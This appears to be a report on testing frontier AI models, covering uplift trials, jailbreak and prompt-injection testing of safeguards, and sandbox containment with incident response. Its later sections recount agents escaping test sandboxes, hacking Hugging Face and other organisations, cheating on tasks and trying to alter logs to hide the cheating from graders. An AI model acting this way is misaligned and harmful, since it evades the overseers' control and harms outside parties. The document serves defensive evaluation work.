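Experience will be slow to correct experts' estimates of how likely an attack is. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. If the first is right, there is a 99% chance of ten years without an attack, and if the second is right, there is a 90% chance. Ten years without an attack would therefore hardly help to show which estimate is better.

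Weighting experts' estimates also fails when all the experts make the same mistake. If they all wrongly believe that beginners cannot learn cell culture from written advice, no way of combining their estimates will reveal the error.

Developers can reduce these problems by splitting a large question into smaller ones. The chance of an attack, for example, depends on how many people try, how many of them get the materials, and how many of those complete the laboratory work. Intelligence agencies may know something about the first two, and the developer can measure part of the third by experiment.

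### Designing an uplift study

Most of the difficulty in an uplift study is deciding what to compare. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the methodological problems of randomised controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to use the model or go without it. This matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more patient than those who don't, and might do better even without it.

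The control group does the task without the model, and the other resources it has determine what the study measures. If participants can use today's internet, including free chatbots, the study measures what the new model adds to what is already available. If they have only the tools of 2021, the baseline OpenAI uses for its High threshold, it measures what AI has added altogether.

The first comparison fits the emphasis on marginal risk in AI 800-1 and is better for deciding whether one release makes things worse, but it can hide a gradual change. If each of ten successive models multiplies the success rate by 1.2, each looks fairly harmless compared with its predecessor, although together they multiply the rate by about six. A developer that can afford both control groups should use both.

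The study also has to stop the control group from using the model secretly. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without the model and 15% with it. If a fifth of the control group uses it anyway, that group's rate rises to 7% and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The study then needs about 240 people in each group instead of 140 to detect the difference reliably.

Participants should resemble the people in the threat model. For a novice threat, that might mean people with some science education and no laboratory experience. They should also practise with the model first, because someone who has never used one may do badly through inexperience that a week of use would fix. Motivation is harder to imitate. Paying a bonus for success helps, but a paid volunteer will probably still give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm.

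The test task should use the same skills as the dangerous activity without creating the danger. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that organisations usually prefer safe substitutes to tasks that closely match the real activity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants NIST to go further and advise developers not to run closely matching tests on the synthesis of dangerous agents that spread between people. Such a test can cause an accident or produce a written procedure that someone could misuse. The center also fears that developers will feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that what a red team found was dangerous.

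The advice to test with harmless substitutes is good, because a safety test that could start an outbreak would be hard to justify. Substitutes do weaken the evidence, since they may be easier or harder than the real task, and the developer has to ask experts to estimate the difference.

**The endpoint** is the result that counts as success, and it can largely determine a study's conclusion. Some studies score written plans. In Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% on average with the internet alone and 63% with Claude Opus 4. But a better plan may not lead to a better result in a laboratory. A physical endpoint, such as a laboratory result, is closer to the harm but much slower and more expensive to measure. With either endpoint, the people who score the results shouldn't know which participants had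 the model.

Participants should have whatever tools an attacker could plausibly use. The Johns Hopkins center wants developers to test whether general models help non-experts use specialised biological AI models, which can design or analyse biological sequences but are hard to operate. A study could give two groups a specialised model and give only one of them a chatbot to help use it.

The center also suggests adding groups that use the same model with different levels of safeguards. Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, 15% with the helpful-only model and 7% with the public version. The model then adds 10 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 8 of them. The disadvantage is that the study gets larger, because each extra group needs as many people as the others.

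### What the laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind. Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with large language models (LLMs) available in mid-2025. The participants carried out a series of real laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus from genetic material. The main endpoint was completing the core of that procedure.

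Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may have helped with individual tasks. The LLM group had a higher success rate on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to a more than 2.5-fold increase. They also found signs that people with LLMs got further through the intermediate steps. They did the pooled analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main endpoint.

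These results suggest that question-based tests can overstate how much a model helps beginners. Models already did well on biology benchmarks in 2025, but access to them did not clearly help beginners finish the work. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice which part of an answer matters, or may understand the advice and still contaminate the sample.

#### What a trial of that size can detect

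The power of a study is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% power. To separate 5% from 15%, the calculation is:

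7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137

A slightly more exact formula gives about 140, or 280 people in all.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 20% | About 75 |

With about 76 people in each group, Hong and colleagues could reliably detect a fourfold increase in the success rate, from 5% to 20%. If the models had tripled the rate to 15%, the trial would have had only about a 55% chance of detecting the increase, and it would probably have missed a doubling.

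After a trial, the confidence interval is more informative than the power calculation. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with LLMs to about 7 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not add 10 points or more to the completion rate for people like these participants. It does not rule out a gain of 6 or 7 points, which would roughly double the control group's rate, from about 7 successes per 100 novices to about 13.

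A trial should therefore be large enough to rule out the uplift the developer considers unacceptable. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a developer could get that result from almost any model by testing only ten people.

#### The draft guidance from NIST

Official guidance on uplift studies is still provisional. NIST's draft, SP 2400-801, is open for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027. Its recommendations may change, so a developer that plans a trial before the final version appears should publish its own reasons for choosing the control group, endpoint and sample size.

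### Are the results worth the wait?

Uplift studies arguably take too long. Developers had released better models by the time Hong and colleagues reported their results. Ellison and colleagues found that models had recently improved on difficult biology tasks, so a result from 2025 may be a poor guide to a model released in late 2026.

But some old results stay useful longer than others. If a 2025 model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor with the same tools probably would too, and the developer can act on that without another trial. A reassuring result goes out of date much sooner, so a developer that relies on one should specify in advance what would invalidate it, such as a 10-point rise on a troubleshooting test or a new feature that lets the model watch the user's work through a camera.

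Developers can also shorten the wait by keeping a laboratory, a protocol and a list of volunteers ready, so they can start a trial as soon as a helpful-only version exists. They would still need a new control group each time, because the internet changes too. If they compared this year's AI users with last year's control group, they could mistake the effects of that change for effects of the model.

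Cost is a harder problem to solve. If 280 people each work for 150 hours at $30 an hour, their pay comes to about $1.3 million, not including the laboratory or supervisors. A company that trains frontier models can afford this for its most serious threat models, and the trial makes most sense when question-based tests indicate that a model is near a threshold. Several developers could also share the cost of a trial, since they need the same control group.

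As with agent tasks, measuring partial progress can make a small study more informative, provided the steps are about equally hard. If nearly everyone gets stuck at the last of five steps, a model that speeds up the first four adds little danger, even though it raises average progress.

Expert estimates are much faster, but experts often disagree. An average hides this, so developers should publish the full range of estimates with the reasons behind them. In the example of the three experts, A might say 2% because beginners usually contaminate their cell cultures, while C says 40% because a model can diagnose the problem from a photograph. A developer can test this in a few weeks with a few dozen beginners, some contaminated cultures and a camera.

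## Testing the safeguards

Testing a helpful-only model shows what people could do with a model that never refused, but the product customers use declines some requests, filters check its inputs and outputs, and the company can close accounts. Safeguard testing measures how much time, skill and money someone would need to get dangerous help from that product.

Measuring how much effort it takes to break the safeguards is more informative than asking only whether they can be broken. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but the effort required varied widely. In tests of the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six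 months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the other's.

### Deciding what the safeguards must withstand

The developer should begin by setting a requirement that a test could show it has not met. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests deriving requirements from the developer's own rules. For example, the rule "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes the requirement "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks", together with a description of the attacker and any assumptions.

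A requirement for safeguards is too vague to test unless it specifies how much effort they must withstand. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer could then require that such a person need at least 40 hours to get useful answers to half of a fixed set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat model.

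The developer also lists its safeguards. UK AISI counts measures that block harmful output, measures that keep out people who might misuse the model, and measures that keep the first two kinds working, such as a process for fixing new flaws. Developers easily forget to test the last kind.

### Choosing the testers

Testers should be at least as capable as the attacker in the threat model. Even when that attacker is a novice, Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. If a specialist needs 40 hours, a novice will probably need longer, so 40 hours is a cautious estimate of the novice's time.

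Matching a government's hackers is much harder. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests making up the difference by giving testers more access or dividing a complex task into pieces. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the filters they face. The company also sees value in keeping testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, since both groups could otherwise overlook the same things.

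How testers are paid also affects the result. Clymer and colleagues would give contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting the model to answer harmful requests, and would not hire anyone who owns shares in the developer. They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others. This keeps people motivated, but a developer should be slow to drop anyone because it could lose someone whose unusual approach takes months to work. Testers also need a promise that the developer won't ban or sue them for doing their job.

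### Testing the whole system

Even a good filter can't stop harmful material that reaches the user without passing through it. In 2025 UK AISI found configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let content in or out without triggering moderation, and a test of the filter alone would have missed them.

Testing all the safeguards at once can be impractical because testers who keep losing their accounts have little time to look for flaws. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the main test without bans. The software tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

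Suppose a tester breaks the safeguards in 6 hours but would have lost three accounts doing so, and the second team needs 10 hours to replace each one. The total effort is 36 hours, and 30 of them are due to the account checks. If the developer dropped those checks to make signing up easier, the product would be much easier to misuse, even though the filters would be as strong as before.

The last part to test is how staff respond to alarms. Testers can set off an alarm without warning the reviewers, and the developer can time how long the reviewers take to act. That time depends heavily on the number of false alarms. If a company handles 10 million conversations a day and its filters wrongly flag 0.01% of them, reviewers have 1,000 harmless conversations to read every day before they get to a real attack.

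### Measuring effort to failure

Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each tester of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The curve is more informative than the time to the first success because it also shows whether the next 50 answers take an hour or a month.

The next step is to convert the extra effort into risk. If an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and can use *Q* of them per day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past them for all *r* requests. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker has the same chance of success after doing the same work, however long it takes:

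*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

Suppose 100 people consider an attack that needs 100 answers. Each person can use five answers a day, and the tests show that the safeguards add 15 days. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days of work | People who persist that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
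| No model | 60 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 35 | 12 | 1.2 |

The model adds 2.6 expected successes without safeguards and 0.8 with them. A developer that has set its limit at 1 could release the model only with safeguards. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds on such measurements would make decisions about release and access more transparent.

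The least reliable estimate in the example is how many people would persist, because nobody can survey would-be attackers. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. A developer should at least try several plausible values for this estimate. If 20 people would persist for 35 days, the protected model adds 1.6 expected successes and fails.

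Hours are also an unstable measure, because a task that takes an expert days by hand may take much less of their time with an automated tool. UK AISI has developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to a February 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*. Developers should therefore record the money and computing power testers used and how many alarms they set off, as well as their hours.

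### Fixing and retesting

When a safeguard fails a test, the developer has to decide whether to block only the input that worked or repair the underlying weakness. Blocking the input is quick, but a small variation may still work. Repairing the weakness takes longer and may mean redesigning the safeguard.

The original testers can then check the repair, but the developer needs new people to look for the next flaw because safeguards can adapt to one team's habits, particularly if the developer trains its filters on that team's attempts. Clymer and colleagues rule out such training, except through the ordinary process that repairs flaws for real users. Otherwise the time to failure would rise more for these testers than for anyone else.

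Retesting should also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. The company Gray Swan offered $10,000 in one of its public red-teaming competitions to people who found models refusing requests they should have allowed. If a developer repairs a flaw by making its model refuse most questions about microbiology, the model becomes less useful to legitimate users, and the test results should show this.

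### Specialists, governments, bounties and competitions

A developer can hire specialists, work with a government institute, pay a bounty to anyone who reports a working jailbreak, or enter its model in an open competition. These methods produce different kinds of evidence.

| Format | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hired specialists | Hours to failure, including the hours of people who found nothing | Ideas that a small team doesn't think of |
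| Government teams | Subtle flaws that take security expertise and inside knowledge to find | How long an outsider without that knowledge would need |
| Paid bounties | Whether anyone in a large and varied group can find a flaw, including after release | The effort of people who gave up and reported nothing |
| Open competitions | How different models compare under similar conditions | How a complete product holds up, with account bans and staff who respond |

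Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) supports part of this comparison. In Anthropic's experience, bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex flaws.

If a company offers $20,000 for breaking its safeguards and nobody claims it, the safeguards may be strong, or perhaps only ten people tried for an evening. The company can find out how much effort participants made by asking them to log their hours and paying them a little for the log.

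Before release, specialists are the best choice for measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A bounty is a sensible addition after release, because new methods keep appearing and more people try them. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as the model is in use, and want testers to be free to search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them where attackers would.

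#### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers, and published the results in March 2026. The competition tested whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent by placing malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The user is the victim in these attacks, so the results do not measure how well a model refuses a malicious user.

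Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with at least one success against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. UK AISI found the same in an earlier competition, and thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a company invests in them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A developer that tests only with attacks collected from less robust models will therefore probably overestimate its safeguards.

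The percentages are approximate, because participants chose which models to attack and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on, so the best and worst scores are not fully comparable. Participants also had advantages over real attackers, because they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the frequency of real attacks.

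### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2025

Government testing has led to specific repairs. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer, and found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After more work, its team of cybersecurity and AI specialists produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

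UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI fixed problems in the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its filters further. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI tested again after each round of changes.

By the end, UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test. It also had prototypes of the safeguards and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which outsiders cannot do.

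Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the flaws they found and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that a patch would not have fixed, so the company restructured its safeguards to remove it.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose what to include. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, but it refers readers to the companies for the findings. Neither company published how many hours the institutes needed to break the safeguards at the start and end of testing. Those two numbers would have shown how much stronger the safeguards became, and a company could publish them without helping an attacker.

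### When testers find nothing

As in capability testing, a report of "no failure found" is only as reliable as the search behind it. In the Gray Swan competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Even against the strongest model, 0.5% of attempts worked. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 61% chance of finding nothing.

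The 3/*n* rule for failed test questions also applies to hours of testing. If testers find no failures in *H* hours, and failures occur at a constant rate, the upper bound on that rate is about 3/*H* per hour. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing for its biological safeguards. If a campaign of that length found nothing, the true rate could still be about one failure per 1,700 hours. At that rate, 10,000 users who each tried for an hour after release might find about six failures. If only 50 hours of testing found nothing, the rate could be as high as one failure per 17 hours, and the same users might find about 600.

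Even this assumes that the testers are as skilled as the users and that the product stays the same. Developers therefore need to keep the record that AI 800-1 suggests for each exercise, and it should also state which safeguards were on. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends similar disclosures for outside assessments. UK AISI has broken the safeguards on every system it has tested, so when a short search finds nothing, readers should question whether the search was adequate before they trust the safeguards.

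### Why a safeguard that fails can be worth having

Safeguards can reduce risk even if experts can break all of them, just as a lock that takes an hour to pick is useful on a street where someone will notice the burglar after ten minutes. They reduce risk if getting past them is slow enough that some attackers give up, or obvious enough that the company can stop the rest.

Each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker. If each one has a 2% chance of drawing a reviewer's attention, someone who needs 200 attempts has a 98% chance of being noticed at least once. This helps only if the company can connect the attempts to one person and a reviewer acts in time.

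The best objection is that only the first attacker has to do the work. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone can copy it in minutes, and a measurement of 40 hours no longer reflects the effort most attackers need. Safety then depends on how quickly the developer learns of the flaw and repairs it. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because attackers still had months of other work to do. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would have kept the risk below that limit.

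That result depends on the values Clymer and colleagues chose and on the type of harm. A month is far too long for an attack that takes a few days or needs only a handful of answers, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Safeguards that fail slowly are also little help with open models, because users can cheaply remove them from their own copies. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked for open protein models, but that further training might undo it.

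UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on models that stay on the company's servers create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability but attackers cannot yet use it easily. The buffer may be short, because in late 2025 open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An attacker blocked by a closed model's safeguards might have had to wait only that long for an open model with similar abilities.

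## Keeping the tests contained

The methods that make a capability test accurate also make it dangerous. Testers switch off the filters, use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, give it hacking tools and let it work for days. In a cyber evaluation, they also score it on how well it breaks into computer systems. In 2026, several test agents broke into organisations that had no part in the tests.

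TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed them between July and October, and about half affected an outside party. The author thinks the true number is over 80, though a security company executive has an interest in a high count.

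### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI used it to estimate the most its models could do and to choose safeguards for release. For that reason, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that customers' versions have, as its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of what followed.

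The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet connection, but they needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server that was connected to the internet. Many agents shared a login for that server. They used the server to leave each other messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet and look for ExploitGym solutions. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

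According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this.

The design of the test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had the right flag through cheating. But some had read the paper about the test's public version, which also checks how an agent found the flag. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra attacks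 could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents misusing the package server | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
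| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the restart. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on them.

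METR and Redwood Research, another research group, independently reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the May and June warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

The sandbox had no real boundary, because the agents could reach a server that could reach the internet. There was also no rule that required staff to stop the run on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping then would also have been cheaper for the company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million.

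### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The test machines were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. TechRadar attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

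OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had reason to know that they were going too far, and one noted that its attack was "potentially outside intended scope". But a model that is wrongly told that every target is simulated can attack a real company while following its instructions exactly. Better-behaved models would not solve that problem, so someone has to check the network before the test starts.

Meta and Google had containment failures in tests run by Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A developer that hires a contractor therefore needs to inspect the contractor's test environment as carefully as its own.

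Government testers have had the same problem. In 122 of its own runs, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8% (95% interval roughly 4% to 15%). At that rate, a campaign of 30 runs would have about a 92% chance of at least one such action, so testers with a live connection should plan for one.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the task.

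These figures are not comparable with the 8% from the live runs, because the tasks and the actions counted were different. But the simulation allowed the institute to let each attack run to the end and count how many succeeded, whereas a responsible tester on the live internet has to stop at the first sign of trouble. The institute could also repeat the test safely, which matters because ten runs would give a tester about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of these attacks from Astra, but only about a 48% chance with Sol.

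### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions, so the guidance does not treat an outsider's hijacking of an agent with a malicious email as primarily a control incident.

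A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system. An incident can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident without hacking anything.

OpenAI's case shows why near-misses are worth recording. On 8 May an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. It tried to get internet access through the package server and failed, which would count as a near-miss. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, other agents had succeeded, which was a control incident. Investigating the failed attempt might have led OpenAI to close the route before any agent got through.

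The definition fits Anthropic's case less clearly. If an operator tells an agent to attack a target and wrongly says the target is simulated, the attack is arguably instructed. However, the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as a possible control incident. A tester should report such a case whether or not it meets the definition, because the effect on the victim is the same.

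### The key practices, stage by stage

The agencies group ten practices into five stages. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says the practices are particularly relevant to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agents tested in red teaming fit that description well.

#### Prepare

The tester gives each agent only the data, tools and accounts it needs for its task. The tester should also build new infrastructure for each run and destroy it afterwards. OpenAI's agents could pass on discoveries because the package server outlasted their runs.

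If the agent needs a network, the tester lists the permitted destinations, blocks all others and sends the traffic through a monitored gateway. An agent can still escape through a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server. The tester should therefore check what each permitted service can reach and whether agents can use it to leave messages.

The tester also writes down the task's scope and includes it in the agent's instructions. This makes a violation easier to recognise, but it cannot replace a technical barrier. Amazon engineer Eric Brandwine told SC Media that security boundaries have to be outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot override them (*Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*).

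Before the test, people and AI systems should attack the controls. The agencies would use AI systems for this only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, because otherwise the check could cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

OpenAI concluded from its own case that controls must overlap and be independent. Suppose a sandbox has three controls that each stop 90% of escape attempts. If the controls fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get past all three, but if they all depend on one server and fail together, 10% of attempts get through.

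#### Detect

The tester monitors the model's reasoning and outputs, the software that runs the agent, the machine and the network. The agent must not be able to alter the monitors or their logs. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders, though OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors saw.

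The agencies also suggest planting canaries, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. A tester could leave a fake password on a machine outside the sandbox. No agent has a legitimate reason to use it, so an alarm is strong evidence of an escape.

Monitors also need testing. A harmless staged escape shows how quickly staff notice, as unannounced alarms do in a safeguard test. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the escape of 8 July. Monitors that use language models can also be attacked, so the agencies advise assuming that an agent's output may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor.

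A TechRadar article criticises the agencies' list of layers to monitor for omitting identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The OpenAI case supports this criticism, because unusual identity-related activity triggered the alert that finally exposed the agents. Testers should therefore monitor identity as well.

#### Respond

The tester decides in advance what will stop a run, so that nobody has to debate it while the run is under way. Triggers should include an unintended action, a failed control, and a monitor that is down or that someone has tampered with. Software should then automatically stop the affected agents and pause similar ones. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

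Disconnecting one machine may not be enough, because the agent may have access to other services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem also came up at the workshop. The tester also has to cancel every login the agent obtained and look for hidden ways back in. Staff can test whether the shutdown works with a stand-down drill, in which they order a whole group of agents to stop and then check that none still has access.

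After an incident, the tester saves the model's weights, the environment and the logs, including records of actions that the controls blocked, before anyone makes repairs. These records matter more than they would for ordinary software because the model may behave differently the second time, so testers can't count on reproducing the incident. Humans should verify the main facts, and if AI systems help with the analysis, some should come from a different model family.

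#### Recover

Before restarting, the tester rebuilds the environment from clean copies, fixes the flaws and confirms that every control works. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, according to the National Law Review.

A replay is necessary but can give false comfort. In early July OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but agents found another within a day of the restart because the server was still connected to the internet. After 20 July OpenAI dealt with the cause by first blocking all outgoing traffic and later removing the server from the research environment.

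If the incident happened during training, the developer must also avoid teaching the model the wrong behaviour. For example, penalising only the escapes that a monitor catches may teach the model to evade the monitor. The agencies call recovery that avoids this problem "training-safe recovery".

#### Report

The tester tells everyone whose systems the agent entered, including systems the agent used only to reach others, and shares timelines and transcripts with their security staff. The tester also makes any reports to the government that the law requires. The agencies ask for voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA and, where appropriate, public disclosure as early as feasible.

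Warnings have often come late. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, according to TechRadar. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. People cannot change a stolen password until they know it was stolen, so a tester should send a first warning within hours, even before it understands what happened.

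### A go/no-go list for starting a test

The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before a test and want it to start only if senior leaders accept the risk. They do not reduce this to a checklist, but their practices and the 2026 cases suggest one. The test should wait unless all of these are true:

1. Someone who did not build the environment has tried to get out of it, using the agent's tools and access, and failed.
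2. Nothing the agent can reach has an unmonitored route to the internet.
3. The agent's instructions state the scope, and someone has checked that they are true, especially if they call a target simulated.
4. The infrastructure is new, the logins work only for this run, and agents cannot contact each other unless the test requires it.
5. Each task has a known solution, or the agent can report that it is stuck and stop.
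6. The monitors have caught a staged escape, and the agent cannot alter the logs.
7. The run stops automatically after an escape or a monitor failure, and a drill has shown that this works for all the agents at once.
8. A named person is on duty with the authority to stop the run and a list of whom to notify.
9. A senior manager has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

The fifth condition draws more on the OpenAI case than on the agencies. It may be too strict for research on unsolved problems, so it allows a way to stop.

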